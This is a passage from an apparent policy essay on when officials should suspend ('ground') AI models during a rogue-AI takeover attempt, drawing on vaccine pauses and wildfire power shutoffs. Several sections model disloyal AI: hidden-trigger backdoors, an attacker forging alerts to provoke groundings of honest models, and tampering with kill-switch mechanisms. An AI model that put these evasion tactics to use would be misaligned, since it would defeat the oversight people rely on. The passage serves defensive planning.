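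They propose estimating the harm of suspending a vaccine from how many people would get their vaccine late, how likely those people were to die if infected, how widespread the virus was, and how many people were waiting for a second dose. Officials could estimate b in much the same way, by asking how many organizations would lose help, how vulnerable they were, how active the attacker was, and how many of the organizations were halfway through a repair.

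The answers differed greatly between places. When the suspensions began, recorded infection rates in Europe ranged from 15 to 1,521 per 100,000 people, so the same delay was far more dangerous in some countries than in others. Age mattered too. Pugh and colleagues cite estimates by the Winton group for every 100,000 people vaccinated:

| Age group | Blood clots caused | Intensive-care admissions prevented, low exposure to the virus | Intensive-care admissions prevented, high exposure |
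|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 127.7 |

The vaccine prevented far more serious illness than it caused among people in their sixties at either level of exposure, but among people in their twenties, whether it prevented more than it caused depended on how much virus was circulating. *Benefits and risks associated with different uses of the COVID-19 vaccine Vaxzevria*, which modeled France when other vaccines were available, also favored using it in people aged 55 and over but not clearly in young adults. Germany restarted vaccination at the end of March for people over 60 and high-priority groups.

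A grounding order could make similar distinctions. If b were 0.15 for a hospital with no other model and 0.01 for a bank with a tested backup, their thresholds would be 46% and about 10%. At a 20% chance of betrayal, the bank should switch to its backup and the hospital should keep its model.

But unlike a blood clot, which endangers only one person, a disloyal model can harm others besides the organization using it. If the hospital were exempt, the model could use its network to attack the bank. Countries face the same problem. The Next Web (2026) reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model from the EU market. If other governments left the model running, European defenders would lose its help while still facing attacks through networks elsewhere.

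Vaccine regulators could also estimate the risk from case counts. By April 7 the European Medicines Agency had reviewed 86 cases of unusual clots among about 25 million vaccinated people. Officials facing a rogue AI would have no comparable count of betrayals.

### Cutting the power to prevent fires

California's power lines are a closer match, because the system that creates the danger also supports the response to it. Lines knocked down by strong winds can start fires, so utilities sometimes cut the power in advance. But electricity runs water systems, emergency call centers and the traffic lights that people rely on in an evacuation. The California State Senate's *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2019) calls this a "dilemma" because either choice can endanger people.

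In 2009 the state's regulator rejected a power shutoff plan from San Diego Gas & Electric because the company had not shown that the benefit of preventing power-line fires would outweigh the harm from other wildfires threatening areas without power. In terms of the formula, the company had counted the power-line fires it would prevent (a) but left out the added harm from other wildfires (b).

Utilities seem to have made the same mistake ten years later. A 2021 proposed decision by the CPUC, the regulator, describes a staff review of power shutoffs in late 2019. The staff concluded that the three large utilities had focused on fire risk without weighing the effect on the public, and that this contributed to the loss of critical water facilities and communications. The utilities disputed this, saying they had considered public safety.

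Utilities may have counted the risk of fire more carefully because they could be held liable for fires. An AI developer might similarly ground its models too readily, because people would blame it for a betrayal but perhaps not for a hospital's weaker defense. The developer would also lose revenue, which would discourage it from grounding them. Whichever incentive is stronger, officials could require whoever orders a grounding to write down the expected harm to defenders first.

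CPUC's *Decision Adopting Phase 3 Revised and Additional Guidelines and Rules* (2021) treats power shutoffs as a last resort. The same rule would be riskier for AI because a rogue AI could spread while officials tried the alternatives.

Utilities may also be able to avoid much of the fire risk without cutting power completely. Research cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2026) found that the risk of ignition can jump sharply once the power flowing through a line passes a certain level, and that keeping the flow below that level greatly reduced the risk. Restricting AI models could work similarly if most of the potential harm comes from a few abilities, such as using passwords, but nobody has shown that it does.

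### How time changes the choice

The formula treats grounding as a single decision, but officials can change their minds as they learn more. *Optimally Scheduling Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (Lesage-Landry, Pellerin and colleagues, 2022) models a utility that checks conditions at the end of each day and decides whether to cut the power the next day. The fire risk needed to justify a shutoff depends partly on whether the power is already off. It is higher for starting a shutoff than for continuing one, because cutting the power and inspecting the lines before turning it back on both cost money.

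Groundings create similar extra work when defenders switch systems, because they have to connect a substitute and later check the original model before reconnecting it. But the harm to defenders may also grow each day as repairs fall behind, which is a reason to end a grounding sooner.

Lesage-Landry and colleagues also consider a utility that has budgeted for a limited number of shutoffs and is penalized for each extra one. An unnecessary shutoff leaves fewer for dangerous days. Similarly, if officials ground models over a false alarm, organizations might be slower to obey the next order.

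A short grounding can have a very different threshold from a long one. Suppose officials consider grounding the models for one day while engineers test them. A disloyal model could steal passwords immediately, so leaving it running that day adds 0.10 to the chance of catastrophe. Losing honest help for the day adds only 0.01, and there isn't time for much displacement. The threshold is about 9% for the one-day grounding, compared with 24% for one that lasts throughout the crisis. If p is 15%, officials should ground the models for the day but not for the whole crisis.

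But the first day may also be when defenders have the best chance of trapping the attacker. If losing the models' help that day adds 0.04, the threshold rises to 29%, and officials should leave the models running. Both calculations assume that officials would learn the same amount whether they ground the models or leave them running.

A test is less useful the more often disloyal models pass it. Suppose p is 30% and honest models always pass. If half of disloyal models also pass, a pass lowers p to about 18%, below the baseline threshold. If nine in ten pass, it lowers p only to 28%, and officials should still ground the models. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) notes that a tampered model can appear to work normally until a trigger activates the hidden fault. Good behavior in the first hours of an attack is therefore only weak evidence of loyalty.

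Officials can also lift a grounding in stages. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused its leading models on research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided workload by workload what could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first. In a takeover attempt, officials could first restore uses that help defenders a lot but give a disloyal model little power, such as reading copies of logs, and leave uses that involve passwords for later.

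However, lifting an order may not restore trust. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* reports that most countries in the European Economic Area resumed vaccination after about a week. But in a poll taken from March 12 to 18, people in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were more likely to call the vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls. The poll was taken around the time of the suspensions, so it doesn't show how long the distrust lasted, or whether it was a reaction to the suspensions or to the reports of clots.

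### How an attacker would use a known rule

Unlike a virus or a windstorm, a rogue AI could plan around a rule it knew. It benefits if officials ground related models that are honest, or if they leave models running that are secretly on its side. It may also know more than officials do about whether the models are honest.

A fixed rule to ground suspicious models would therefore give the attacker a reason to provoke a grounding, for example by imitating a related model's style or attacking someone through a stolen customer account. Suppose officials start with a p of 10%, and an alert appears 60% of the time if the models are disloyal and 5% if they are honest. Without forgery, the alert raises p to 57%, well above the baseline threshold. If the attacker forges the alert half of the time when the models are honest, it raises p to only 11%, so officials who didn't allow for forgery would ground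 models that were probably honest.

An automatic rule might also make disloyal models act sooner, because a model that expected officials to ground it after the first sign of trouble would have little reason to wait.

A fixed rule never to ground related models would protect any that were secretly helping the attacker, because officials would have to leave them running however suspicious they looked. The rule would also give an attacker more reason to tamper with widely used models beforehand, because nobody would remove them once the attack began.

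Leaving the decision to officials makes it harder for an attacker to predict, but it also takes longer. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Inside companies, it may be unclear who can make the decision. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' public documents name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

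Gruetzemacher recommends automatic stops for accidents but considers them generally unsuitable for the most severe shutdowns, because a false alarm would do so much harm. He also wants automatic stops to disconnect systems by default if someone tampers with the stopping mechanism. That is sensible after an accident, but a rogue AI could use it to disconnect the defenders' models by tampering with the mechanism.

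A capable AI might work out even secret triggers, so reducing what the attacker gains would be more reliable. Tricking officials into grounding honest models adds 0.06 to the chance of catastrophe in the baseline case, but only 0.02 if there is a good substitute for those models. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to shut down infrastructure if society can cope with the shutdown, and that a rogue AI will find it harder to plan a takeover if it expects leaders to order one.

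Officials could also rely more on evidence that the attacker can't easily forge. Logs from a network under attack are easy to fake, but results from testing a clean copy of the related model on an isolated computer are harder to fake. During those tests, officials could restrict the models to work that people can check, and ground them only if the results were bad. A forged alert would then slow the defenders somewhat, but they would still have the models' help reading the logs.
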